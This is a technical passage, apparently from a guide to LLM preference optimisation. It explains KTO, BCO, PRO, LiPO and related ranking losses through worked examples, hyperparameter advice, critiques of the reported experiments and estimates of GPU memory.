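This estimate is rough because it measures how much the policy has changed on irrelevant replies, not on the ones it would write. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoided the correctly matched responses because people had often picked them for being very good or very bad, which would make their log-ratios unusually large. The estimate requires an extra forward pass. If SFT has already used the same desirable responses, a team can skip the estimate and set $z_0=0$, because it would soon fall to about zero anyway.

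No gradient passes through $z_0$, so it affects the size of each example's gradient but not its direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a policy which bluntly raises a good response's probability will also raise the KL divergence and make no progress. That is true of the loss value, but the gradient has no term that would keep $z_0$ low.

### The three responses under KTO

Suppose an annotator labels A from the worked example desirable, and B and C undesirable. With $\beta=0.1$, $z_0=0.2$ and both weights at 1, the losses are:

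| Response | Label | Log-ratio | Log-ratio minus $z_0$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Desirable | +1 | +0.8 | $1-\sigma(0.08)=0.480$ |
| B | Undesirable | 0 | −0.2 | $1-\sigma(0.02)=0.495$ |
| C | Undesirable | −1 | −1.2 | $1-\sigma(0.12)=0.470$ |

Before training, every log-ratio and $z_0$ were zero, so each loss was 0.5. B's loss has fallen even though its probability has not changed, because the reference point $z_0$ has risen above B's log-ratio. If the annotator had labelled B desirable, its loss would have risen to 0.505.

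DPO's loss for A and B stayed the same when their log-ratios fell to −4 and −5, and KTO's average loss would barely change. With $z_0$ still at 0.2, A's loss would rise to 0.603 and B's would fall to 0.373, but their sum would rise only from 0.975 to 0.976. Anyone running KTO should therefore track desirable and undesirable responses separately.

### Why very easy and very hard examples stop counting

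The gradient of the loss for a desirable response is

$$-\lambda_D\,\beta\,s(1-s)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x),\qquad s=\sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y)-z_0)\big)$$

For an undesirable response the sign is positive and $\lambda_U$ replaces $\lambda_D$. The factor $s(1-s)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the log-ratio equals the reference point, and it shrinks towards zero in both directions. DPO's corresponding factor shrinks only for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly:

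| Scaled distance, $\beta(h(y)-z_0)$ for KTO or $\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]$ for DPO | KTO's factor, desirable response | DPO's factor |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (very hard) | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 (very easy) | 0.007 | 0.007 |

KTO adds up log-ratios without dividing by length, so long responses reach the flat parts of the curve sooner. At $\beta=0.1$, a scaled distance of −5 means a log-ratio 50 below the reference point. A ten-token response rarely gets that far, but a 500-token response does if its tokens become about 10% less likely on average.

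Because of the flat parts, KTO tolerates wrong labels but can also ignore correct ones that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO can therefore underfit complex preferences, and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. At $\beta=0.01$, a log-ratio 50 below the reference point gives a factor of 0.235, close to the maximum.

### Choosing the settings

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that results depended more on the learning rate than on any other setting. The best rate for KTO was usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO. For models of about eight billion parameters, they recommend starting at 0.000005 with the AdamW optimiser, compared with DPO's default of 0.0000005.

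Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, recommends a lower learning rate, at most 0.000001 for most models when $\beta$ is 0.1 and less when $\beta$ is smaller. A search from 0.000001 to 0.000005 covers both recommendations. If the log-ratios of desirable and undesirable responses both fall, the learning rate is probably too high. The log-ratio of desirable responses may stay flat in a healthy run if the starting model was already good at producing them.

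A reasonable default for $\beta$ is 0.1. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.01 to 0.1 for a model that has already had SFT on the same data, and 0.1 to 0.5 for a strong instruction-tuned model.

Microbatch size matters because each microbatch supplies its own estimate of $z_0$. A microbatch needs at least two examples, since the estimate pairs prompts with outputs from other examples, and Hugging Face recommends at least four. Accumulating gradients over many small microbatches increases the effective batch size but does not improve the estimates of $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues used an effective batch size of 32 and recommend 8 to 128.

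The weights correct for having more of one label than the other. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, the recommended range is

$$1\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\;\le\;\frac{3}{2}$$

For a dataset with 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable responses and $\lambda_U=1$, $\lambda_D$ would be between 10 and 15. For the reverse imbalance, which might come from a product with mostly satisfied users, $\lambda_D$ would be 1 and $\lambda_U$ between 6.7 and 10. The range is a rule of thumb. A weighted ratio of 4:3 worked best on a mixture of human preference datasets and 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a ratio below 1 when avoiding bad outputs, such as toxic ones, matters most.

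Large batches are safer for data as uneven as the 1:10 dataset, because weights do not make rare examples appear more often. A random batch of 32 from that dataset contains no desirable response about 5% of the time, compared with about 47% for a batch of 8.

### Human-aware losses and the offline PPO test

Before designing KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues looked for signs of prospect theory in existing methods. They define a human-aware loss as one built from a value function applied to a response's log-ratio, measured against an expected log-ratio, the reference point. DPO and PPO's clipped objective both qualify. Such a loss must be constant whenever the policy and the reference model are identical. This requirement excludes SLiC, which adds a language-modelling term to a loss on pairs, and conditional SFT, which puts a good or bad marker before each training response. ORPO doesn't qualify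 either, because its loss depends only on the policy.

The version of *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* published in 2024 required the value function of a human-aware loss to show diminishing sensitivity to gains. The current revision requires only that the function never decrease, so a loss can qualify as human-aware without closely matching human judgement.

To test whether the human-aware property mattered, the team trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion. The data combined HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and SHP, a set of preferences drawn from Reddit. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the SFT targets. Up to seven billion parameters, none of the methods improved much on SFT. DPO and an offline form of PPO, which have the property, matched or beat SLiC and conditional SFT, which lack it, at every size, but the difference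 was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. With only two methods in each group, the test can't show that the property caused the difference.

The offline PPO variant had more influence on KTO. Using rewards of only +1 and −1, it matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B. The team never updated the snapshot that PPO clips against, so they widened the clipping range from the usual 0.8–1.2 to 0.25–4.0. They also kept a KL penalty and stopped the critic's gradients from reaching the policy. With no fresh responses and no reward model, the variant kept little of PPO besides its loss function, and it was still sensitive to its settings. But a reward of +1 or −1 carries no more information than a good or bad label, which suggested that a better loss might work without preference pairs.

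### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues repeated the test on the same seven models, splitting each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example for KTO. After SFT, KTO performed about as well as DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Without SFT, DPO produced rambling responses that invented whole conversations. KTO kept responses about the same length, and on the two largest Llama models it did about as well without SFT as with it. All the methods used DPO's default learning rate, which may have put KTO at a disadvantage.

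When KTO is trained on split preference pairs, it might still benefit from the pairing, because each desirable response has an undesirable counterpart elsewhere in the data. The team tested this on Llama-7B by discarding up to 90% of the desirable responses while keeping all the undesirable ones. With 90% discarded, most undesirable responses had no counterpart and the dataset was 55% of its original size. KTO, with $\lambda_D$ raised to 13.33, still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs.

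A stricter test trained Mistral 7B with KTO on only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, which cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred this model's outputs to the dataset's own responses in 63.1% of comparisons, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. These results show that KTO works without pairs, but the 90% margins of error, nearly four points each way, are too wide to show that it beats DPO with so much less data. Human judges saw a clearer difference between the full-data models. With 214 comparisons for each method, KTO won 72.9% and DPO won 62.1%, a statistically significant gap.

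The largest gains came from one pass of UltraFeedback on Zephyr-β-SFT, a Mistral 7B model that had been through SFT on UltraChat. The table includes tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), varied reasoning (BBH) and questions in several languages (TydiQA), along with altered versions of KTO:

| Method | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
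| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| ORPO, $\lambda=0.1$ | 36.5 | 47.5 | 38.5 | 5.0 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, $z_0=0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, logarithmic value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

KTO's 13.5-point gain over DPO on GSM8K is too large to be chance, but some of it may reflect weak baselines, because DPO barely changed the SFT model. If the ORPO run also used DPO's default learning rate, its rate was less than a tenth of the one Hong and colleagues had used. KTO also lost five points on TydiQA, a result that appears only in the paper's appendix.

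Tests of altered versions of the loss suggest that the flattening of the value function matters more than the exact reference point. Removing the reference point lowered the GSM8K score by 4.0 points, but every score in that column is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a sample of only 200 questions and a standard error of about 3.5 points. Using $\log\sigma$ as the value function, as DPO does, keeps the gradient large on hard examples, and it lowered scores much more, by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH. With a linear value function, which flattens on neither side, the BBH score collapsed.

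*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) makes the opposite choice. Its method, BCO, trains the policy as a classifier whose score is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, minus a shift $\delta$. For a good response with score $a$ and a bad one with score $b$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(-b)=\log\big(1+e^{b-a}+e^{-a}+e^{b}\big)\;\ge\;\log\big(1+e^{b-a}\big)$$

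The right-hand side is the DPO loss for the same two responses, so minimising the classifier's loss also lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The extra terms are smallest when $\delta$ is midway between the two unshifted scores. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) favours BCO over KTO because BCO's gradients stay informative across samples.

BCO performed better on real binary feedback with two base models, StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral 7B. It also corrects for differences between the kinds of prompt that receive good and bad labels, so these results do not isolate the effect of the logarithm. They still make BCO worth trying when users tend to rate one kind of request up and another down.

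### When people contradict one another

Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for KTO's results. Suppose a share $p$ of people, more than half, prefer response A to response B, and the rest prefer B. The best policy under DPO satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

In the worked example, the reference model is about 20 times as likely to write B as A. At $\beta=0.1$, if 60% of people prefer A, DPO's best policy writes A 2.9 times as often as B. If only 55% do, it writes B, the minority's choice, 2.7 times as often as A. This is the intended effect of the KL penalty, since a narrow majority implies only a small difference in reward. DPO's implied reward still ranks A higher.

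The current theorem shows that, with equal weights, each KTO update makes the majority's response more likely relative to the other. The 2024 version made the stronger claim that the best KTO policy would always produce the majority's response. The revision therefore compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO also moves towards the majority's response at the start of training, but it stops once its implied rewards match the 55% split. In the two-response case that the proof covers, KTO keeps moving towards the majority's response, though more and more slowly.

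Following the majority is an advantage when the minority labels are mistakes. But if they reflect different tastes, KTO gradually removes the minority's choice, which Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge conflicts with many theories of fairness.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that a loss can fit people's preferences perfectly without capturing how good they find each response. For example, rewards of 2 and 1 for two responses imply the same 73% preference and the same best policy as rewards of −1 and −2. With a fixed reference point, however, KTO's value function gives both responses higher values when the rewards are 2 and 1. They think this limitation may help explain why human judges favoured KTO by a wider margin than GPT-4 did, but they did not test the idea.

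### Labelling parts of a response

A single label for a long answer does not show which part was good or bad. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addressed this for mathematics by adding a second KTO loss that applies to each reasoning step, with its own log-ratio and reference point. A program checked the final answer, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged the steps, given the correct solution. In each training round, the current model wrote eight solutions per problem.

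After three rounds of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 53.4% to 60.6% with ordinary KTO and to 63.2% with Step-KTO. Ordinary KTO accounted for most of the gain, and the step labels led to 13 more correct answers. The share of correct answers that contained a faulty step fell from 27.3% to 21.1% with KTO and to 19.9% with Step-KTO. On the 70-billion-parameter version, which had one round of training, the step labels led to only three more correct answers. Step-KTO also needs reference solutions, which many tasks lack.

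In code, the function is a more natural unit to label than the reasoning step. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, split programs into functions and labelled each one by running automatically generated tests on it. The benefit over ordinary KTO was small. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct went from 11.5% to 12.8% on BigCodeBench Hard, or two more of its 148 problems, and from 11.6% to 12.7% on LiveCodeBench. Repeating the runs with three random seeds gave gains on both benchmarks.

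The study's evidence about labels is stronger. Replacing the functions that failed their own tests with correct versions repaired 74.9% of failing programs, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%. Nechnech and colleagues then tried GPT-5.4 mini as the judge instead of running the tests. It agreed with the tests on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones, and training on its labels gave worse models. Marking nearly half the passing functions as failing evidently introduced more noise than KTO could tolerate.

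### Fresh responses and a moving reference model

KTO was originally trained on a fixed dataset, but it can also learn from responses generated during training. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) ran KTO in rounds of 1,024 prompts. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became a desirable example and the lowest-scoring one an undesirable example. The updated policy then served as the reference model for the next round. Choosing the examples this way worked better than labelling responses good or bad by fixed score thresholds.

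On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate was 1.3 to 1.6 times as high when DPO, KTO or GRPO trained it on fresh responses instead of a fixed dataset. "Humanline" versions of these losses are meant to give the same benefit without constant sampling. They add a part of prospect theory that KTO left out, people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Each version regularly replaces the reference model with the policy from the previous step, and limits each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss.

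With these changes, all three methods did about as well on the fixed dataset as the standard versions did on fresh responses. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but closing the gap also required clipping. The psychological explanation remains an assumption, because nobody has measured how people perceive the probabilities of a model's outputs.

Switching to the humanline version means retuning the learning rate or the limit on gradient size, and it does not make up for poor data. When the researchers sorted the fixed dataset by each response's average log-probability per token under the starting model, DPO trained on the lowest quarter did significantly worse than DPO trained on the rest. A team can compute this average before training, and a low value suggests that fresh responses would be better.

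## Running PRO and other ranking losses

PRO learns from a whole ranked list of responses, whereas KTO learns from one labelled response at a time. Song and colleagues started from the loss for a reward model, replaced the reward with a score computed from the policy, and extended the comparison from two responses to many. Like ORPO, PRO has an SFT term and no reference model.

### From a pair to a whole list

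A response's score in PRO is its average log-probability per token, which is the logarithm of ORPO's $P$:

$$s(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

For two responses, with $y_1$ ranked above $y_2$, the ranking loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(y_1)}}{e^{s(y_1)}+e^{s(y_2)}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(y_1)-s(y_2)\big)$$

This is SimPO's loss with $\beta=1$ and no margin. With $n$ responses, the best one can compete against all the others at once:

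$$-\log\frac{e^{s(y_1)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{s(y_i)}}$$

That loss ignores the order of everything below first place. PRO therefore removes the best response, compares the second with those that remain, and continues down the list:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{e^{s(y_k)}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n}e^{s(y_i)}}$$

The Plackett–Luce model describes a judge who ranks in the same way, picking a favourite from the whole list, then a favourite from the rest, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The probability of the ranking is the product of these pick probabilities, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$ is its negative log, with $s$ in place of the reward. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) notes that Plackett and Luce arrived at the model independently.

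DPO also has a Plackett–Luce version, which uses $\beta$ times the log-ratio as the score. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* that the intractable term $Z(x)$ cancels at every stage of the ranking, just as it does for a pair.

PRO's full loss adds imitation of the top response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}+0.05\,(l-1)^2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

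Here $l$ is the length of the ranking. The SFT weight is 0.05 for a pair, 0.2 for three responses and 0.8 for five.

### The three responses under PRO

| | A (first) | B (second) | C (third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score $s$ | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| $e^s$ | 0.449 | 0.549 | 0.301 |

Comparing A with the whole list gives $-\log(0.449/1.299)=1.062$, and comparing B with C gives $-\log(0.549/0.850)=0.437$. The SFT term adds $0.2\times0.8=0.16$, for a total of about 1.66. If all three scores were equal, the six possible orders would be equally likely and the ranking terms would add up to $\log 6=1.79$. Here they add up to 1.50, so the policy's scores give the human order a probability of 22% instead of 17%.

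In the gradient, the first comparison pushes A's score up with a weight of 0.65, and B's and C's down with weights of 0.42 and 0.23. The second pushes B up and C down, each with a weight of 0.35. B therefore gets a small net downward push of 0.07, even though the policy currently prefers it to A, while C gets a downward push of 0.59. All-pairs training also gives a middle response opposing pushes, since it wins some comparisons and loses others.

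### Temperatures

Song and colleagues use temperatures based on a reward model's scores to penalise much worse responses more heavily. At each stage, they multiply each lower-ranked response's $s$ by the gap between its reward and the winner's, and the winner's $s$ by the largest of these gaps.

This works only while the gaps are small. Average log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying one by a large gap makes it more negative and shrinks that response's term in the loss, as if the model already ranked it low. For a response with score $s$ and gap $g$, the downward push is proportional to $g\,e^{gs}$, which grows with $g$ only until $g=1/|s|$. Suppose the reward model gives A, B and C rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The first comparison then pushes C down 1.7 times as hard as B, as intended. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, it pushes B down three times as hard as C, which is more lopsided than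 with no temperatures. Anyone who uses the temperatures should check the scale of the rewards first.

### What the original experiments support

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF for two passes, with a learning rate of 0.000005 and a batch size of 112. They then added a response from Alpaca-7B or ChatGPT to each pair and let a reward model sort the three. A different reward model scored the trained policies, on a scale that runs up to 100:

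| Training data | SFT on the best response | RLHF | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 48.83 | 48.93 | 52.75 | 55.35 |
| Pairs plus an Alpaca response | 57.66 | 57.28 | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| Pairs plus a ChatGPT response | 63.83 | 58.65 | 64.10 | 67.97 |

PRO's lead on the original pairs doesn't show whether training on longer rankings helps, because with two responses PRO is an ordinary pairwise loss plus a little SFT. The lead was also uneven, since PRO beat DPO by 8.5 points on harmlessness but trailed it by 1.6 on the basic helpfulness subset. RLHF gained only 0.1 over SFT, which suggests the run was poorly tuned.

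Trained on the lists with a ChatGPT response, PRO came within a point of ChatGPT's own score of 68.48. Adding ChatGPT's responses raised PRO's score by 12.6 points, but it raised the score of plain SFT on the best response by 15, so most of PRO's improvement probably came from the better text.

PRO did less well with human judges than with the reward model. Three annotators compared replies from the PRO model trained on the original pairs with the dataset's preferred replies, and PRO won 22.5% of the comparisons, lost 21.25% and tied the rest. These percentages fit a sample of 80 prompts, which would mean 18 wins and 17 losses. GPT-4 preferred PRO by 55% to 41%. Song and colleagues write that both people and GPT-4 significantly favoured PRO, which is not a fair description of the human result.

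Removing the SFT term from the loss cut BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference reply, from 21.54 to 9.85 on the original pairs, but reward fell only from 55.35 to 53.25. A team that watched reward alone could easily miss the damage. Removing the temperatures while keeping the SFT term had little effect, and reward on the ChatGPT lists rose slightly, from 67.97 to 68.40. Removing both did the most damage, lowering BLEU to 5.14 and reward to 46.17 on the original pairs.

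The most awkward result for PRO is that its distinguishing feature, the repeated comparisons down the list, contributed almost nothing to reward in lists of three. When Song and colleagues kept only the comparison of the best response with all the others, reward fell by 0.6 points on the Alpaca lists and 0.2 on the ChatGPT lists.

### Longer and more varied lists

Song and colleagues also extended the lists to five responses. The first extra response brought most of the benefit when Alpaca was the only source, but each further response helped when the source was ChatGPT. Variety also helped, as adding one response from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca. A mixture of Curie, Alpaca and ChatGPT responses worked almost as well as three from ChatGPT.

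The results support adding good and varied responses, but they don't isolate the value of a longer ranking. Going from two responses to five also raises the SFT weight sixteenfold, so the policy imitates the top response much more strongly, and a longer list is likely to have a better top response.

Later work also found limits to sampling more responses from one model. *DCRM* (2025) picks a good training pair from a pool of responses. Increasing the pool from 5 to 8 raised LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 22.4% to 23.4%. In *HPS* (2025), going from 5 to 100 responses per prompt left BLEU and reward roughly unchanged, although the trained model separated preferred from rejected responses by a wider margin.

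### NDCG and LiPO

Search engines have a similar problem, since a mistake in the first result matters more than one in the ninth. The usual measure there is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Each item has a quality label $\psi$ between 0 and 1, and

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_i\frac{2^{\psi_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\text{rank}_i)}$$

The numerator increases with quality, and the denominator reduces the weight of lower positions. Dividing DCG by its value for the ideal order gives NDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

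Suppose A, B and C have labels of 1, 0.5 and 0, so their gains are 1, 0.414 and 0. The discounts for the three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2. The ideal order has a DCG of $1+0.414/1.585=1.261$. The policy in the worked example ranks them B, A, C by average log-probability, which gives a DCG of $0.414+1/1.585=1.045$ and an NDCG of 0.83. The order A, C, B would have an NDCG of 0.96, so swapping the bottom two lowers NDCG much less than swapping the top two.

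LiPO-λ, the main method in the LiPO study, applies this idea to DPO. It computes the DPO loss for every pair in a list and weights each pair by how much DCG would change if the two responses swapped places in the policy's current ranking. LiPO scores responses by log-ratio, which already puts them in the right order in the example. The weight is 0.50 for A and C, 0.22 for A and B, and 0.05 for B and C, whereas DPO on all pairs would weight them equally. The weights also depend on the labels. If A and C kept their positions but had labels of 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.99 and 0.01, their weight would be about 50 times smaller. LiPO-λ therefore gives near-ties little influence without needing PRO's awkward temperatures.

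Liu and colleagues tested this with a 770-million-parameter policy, which wrote eight responses to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair, and each response's label was its average chance of winning. On HH-RLHF, Google's PaLM 2 preferred LiPO-λ's replies to the SFT targets 47.9% of the time, against 44.8% for DPO on all pairs. On Reddit summaries the figures were 68.3% and 67.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Human raters favoured LiPO-λ's summaries more clearly, choosing them as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for all-pairs DPO and 16% for Plackett–Luce DPO. LiPO-λ was the only loss that improved steadily as lists grew longer. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) has since used the same weighting to align models across languages.

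The LiPO study labels its Plackett–Luce loss "PRO", but unlike PRO, that loss uses log-ratios and has no SFT term. *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) tested the two separately on lists of eight responses. With the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, GPT-4 preferred PRO's replies to the dataset's chosen ones 37.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% for Plackett–Luce DPO and 37.4% for SFT alone. Both methods use much the same ranking model, so PRO's weakness here probably lay in its scores or its SFT term. On a list of eight, the original formula would give that term a large weight of 2.45.

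### Training on a smooth version of NDCG

LiPO uses NDCG only to weight pairs. Training on NDCG directly is harder because it changes only when two responses swap places, so its gradient is zero between swaps.

Two papers from October 2024 avoid this problem by using a soft sort, in which each position holds a weighted mixture of responses. Zhou and colleagues use a sorting network, which repeatedly compares neighbours and swaps them, but only partly when their scores are close. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) uses a formula with a temperature setting. Lowering the temperature brings the result closer to a true sort.

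Zhao and colleagues found that performance tended to decline as the approximation to NDCG became more accurate, probably because more of the curve became flat. They settled on a temperature of 1.

Both methods beat LiPO-λ or its weighting scheme on small models, but the lead almost disappeared at seven billion parameters. When Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, their method scored 26.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 25.3% for LiPO. Zhao and colleagues reported averages over four tests of 80.9% for smooth NDCG and 80.7% for LiPO's weighting. LiPO looks like the more sensible place to start because it is a small change to DPO.

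Zhou and colleagues' method also changes how responses are scored. It uses average log-probability, as PRO does, but adds to the scores of lower-ranked responses, so better responses must beat them by a margin. Replacing this score with DPO's log-ratio lowered performance by 4.5 points on the half-billion-parameter model. Adding the score to PiRank, an older ranking loss, raised its win rate by 16 points. Comparisons of ranking losses that also change the score can therefore overstate the effect of the loss.

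### Whole rankings against the same data in pairs

The cleanest test of a ranking loss holds the lists and the score fixed and changes only whether training uses whole rankings or pairs. Four studies compared DPO on all pairs from a list with its Plackett–Luce version. The table gives win rates, against different opponents in different studies:

| Test | All pairs | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, summaries | 67.1% | 67.1% |
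| Liu and colleagues, dialogue | 44.8% | 43.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 0.5 billion parameters | 33.9% | 35.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 1.8 billion parameters | 56.2% | 55.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 0.5 billion parameters | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Tang and Feng, 8 billion parameters | 38.5% | 47.7% |

The three studies from 2024 show essentially no difference, but using more of the responses helped. In Zhao and colleagues' test of a seven-billion-parameter model, DPO on only the best and worst responses scored 74.8%, well below either version in the table. Comparing the best response with each of the others scored 86.7%, higher than using all the pairs.

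*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) is the exception. Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on lists of five responses, using only which two were best and in what order. Splitting these lists into pairs lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate by nine points. But the all-pairs version did slightly worse even than ordinary DPO with one pair per prompt (40.2%), which suggests a problem with that run. Each list yields seven pairs, four of which contain the same best response. If those pairs were spread across the dataset, the policy may have overfitted, as InstructGPT's reward model did. Liu and colleagues avoided this by computing the loss for a whole list at once.

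Tang and Feng's other results give little reason to collect full rankings. A model trained with the same kind of loss on just the best of five responses scored 48.1%, so knowing the second-best response added nothing. Their strongest loss used another ranking model, Mallows-RMJ, in which the chance of each choice depends on the order of the rewards but not on the gaps between them. Training with this loss on the top two of five gave a length-controlled score of 42.0%, compared with 39.9% for the full order. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower ranks are harder to judge and add noise. An annotator who picks the best two of five may therefore provide as much useful information as one who sorts all five.

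The Mallows loss also scored 48.7% on plain pairs, compared with 40.2% for DPO. Its gradient, like KTO's, shrinks when the policy strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with a label. Part of the advantage in Tang and Feng's study may come from this gradient behaviour rather than from rankings.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) argue in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* for training on whole rankings, because treating pairs from one list as separate observations ignores the statistical dependence between them. They compared DPO with its Plackett–Luce version for an equal number of training steps on lists of five. The Plackett–Luce version raised the rank correlation between the policy's ordering of fixed responses and the target ordering from 0.100 to 0.113 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and by about 0.005 on two other models. These gains are small, and a step on a list of five may cover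 more text than a step on a pair. The comparison also measured how well the policy sorts existing responses, not how well it writes new ones.

The paper's own method, f-RPO, improved the correlation more, to between 0.149 and 0.165 on the same Qwen model. One version resembles KTO with a reference point of zero. It gives each response a positive weight for the ranks below it and a negative weight for the ranks above it. For a list of three, the net weights are $+2/3$, $+1/9$ and $-7/9$, so B, the middle response, is almost neutral. The loss is half the weighted sum of $-\sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ is the log-ratio. In AlpacaEval comparisons with the untrained base model, this version won 81% on Qwen 1.5B and 55% on Llama 8B, compared with 57% and 49% for Plackett–Luce DPO. Because Plackett–Luce DPO lost to the base model on Llama 8B, it was probably tuned badly, so the size of f-RPO's lead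 is uncertain.

### When the order is doubtful

Haldar and colleagues kept only lists in which neighbouring responses had clearly different reward scores. This is a reasonable precaution for any loss that enforces the whole order, though it discards data. Wu and colleagues keep doubtful lists and change the loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{observed order})+\rho\,\mathcal{L}(\text{worst order})$$

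The weight $\rho$ sets how much to distrust the label. The worst order is always the reverse of the policy's current ranking, so finding it takes only a sort, even though eight responses have 40,320 possible orders. For A, B and C, with Plackett–Luce DPO at $\beta=0.1$, the observed order has a loss of 1.646 and the worst order, C, B, A, has a loss of 1.946, so the robust loss at $\rho=0.1$ is 1.676. As the policy grows more confident in one order, the loss for the reverse order rises, which discourages extreme gaps between scores.

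In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the correction mostly preserved performance when the labels were clean and helped most when the errors were at the top of the ranking. It also made longer lists more reliable when a reward model ranked new responses during training.

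## Counting the cost in memory, computation and labels

PPO keeps four models in memory and trains two of them, while PRO keeps and trains only one. Differences like this largely determine how many GPUs a run needs, and a team can estimate them before renting any. The memory and computation figures in this section are rough estimates for a model with 8 billion parameters. They scale in proportion to model size, so readers can adjust them for other models.

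### Memory for full fine-tuning

Training one parameter with the Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes for its weight. A billion parameters therefore need about 16 GB to train and 2 GB to store frozen. The PPO figures in the table are for a critic and reward model that are each as large as the policy.

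| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO, PRO | Policy | None | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |
| DPO, KTO | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB | 1,260 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference and reward models | 160 GB | 1,400 GB |
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference and reward models | 288 GB | 2,520 GB |

On GPUs with 80 GB each, ORPO needs at least two for the 8-billion-parameter model and PPO at least four. Both need more in practice because training also stores activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses to compute gradients. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* notes that one of the largest activations is the table of scores for every vocabulary entry at every position. With a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, the scores for a single 2,048-token response take up about 1.2 GB at 32-bit precision.

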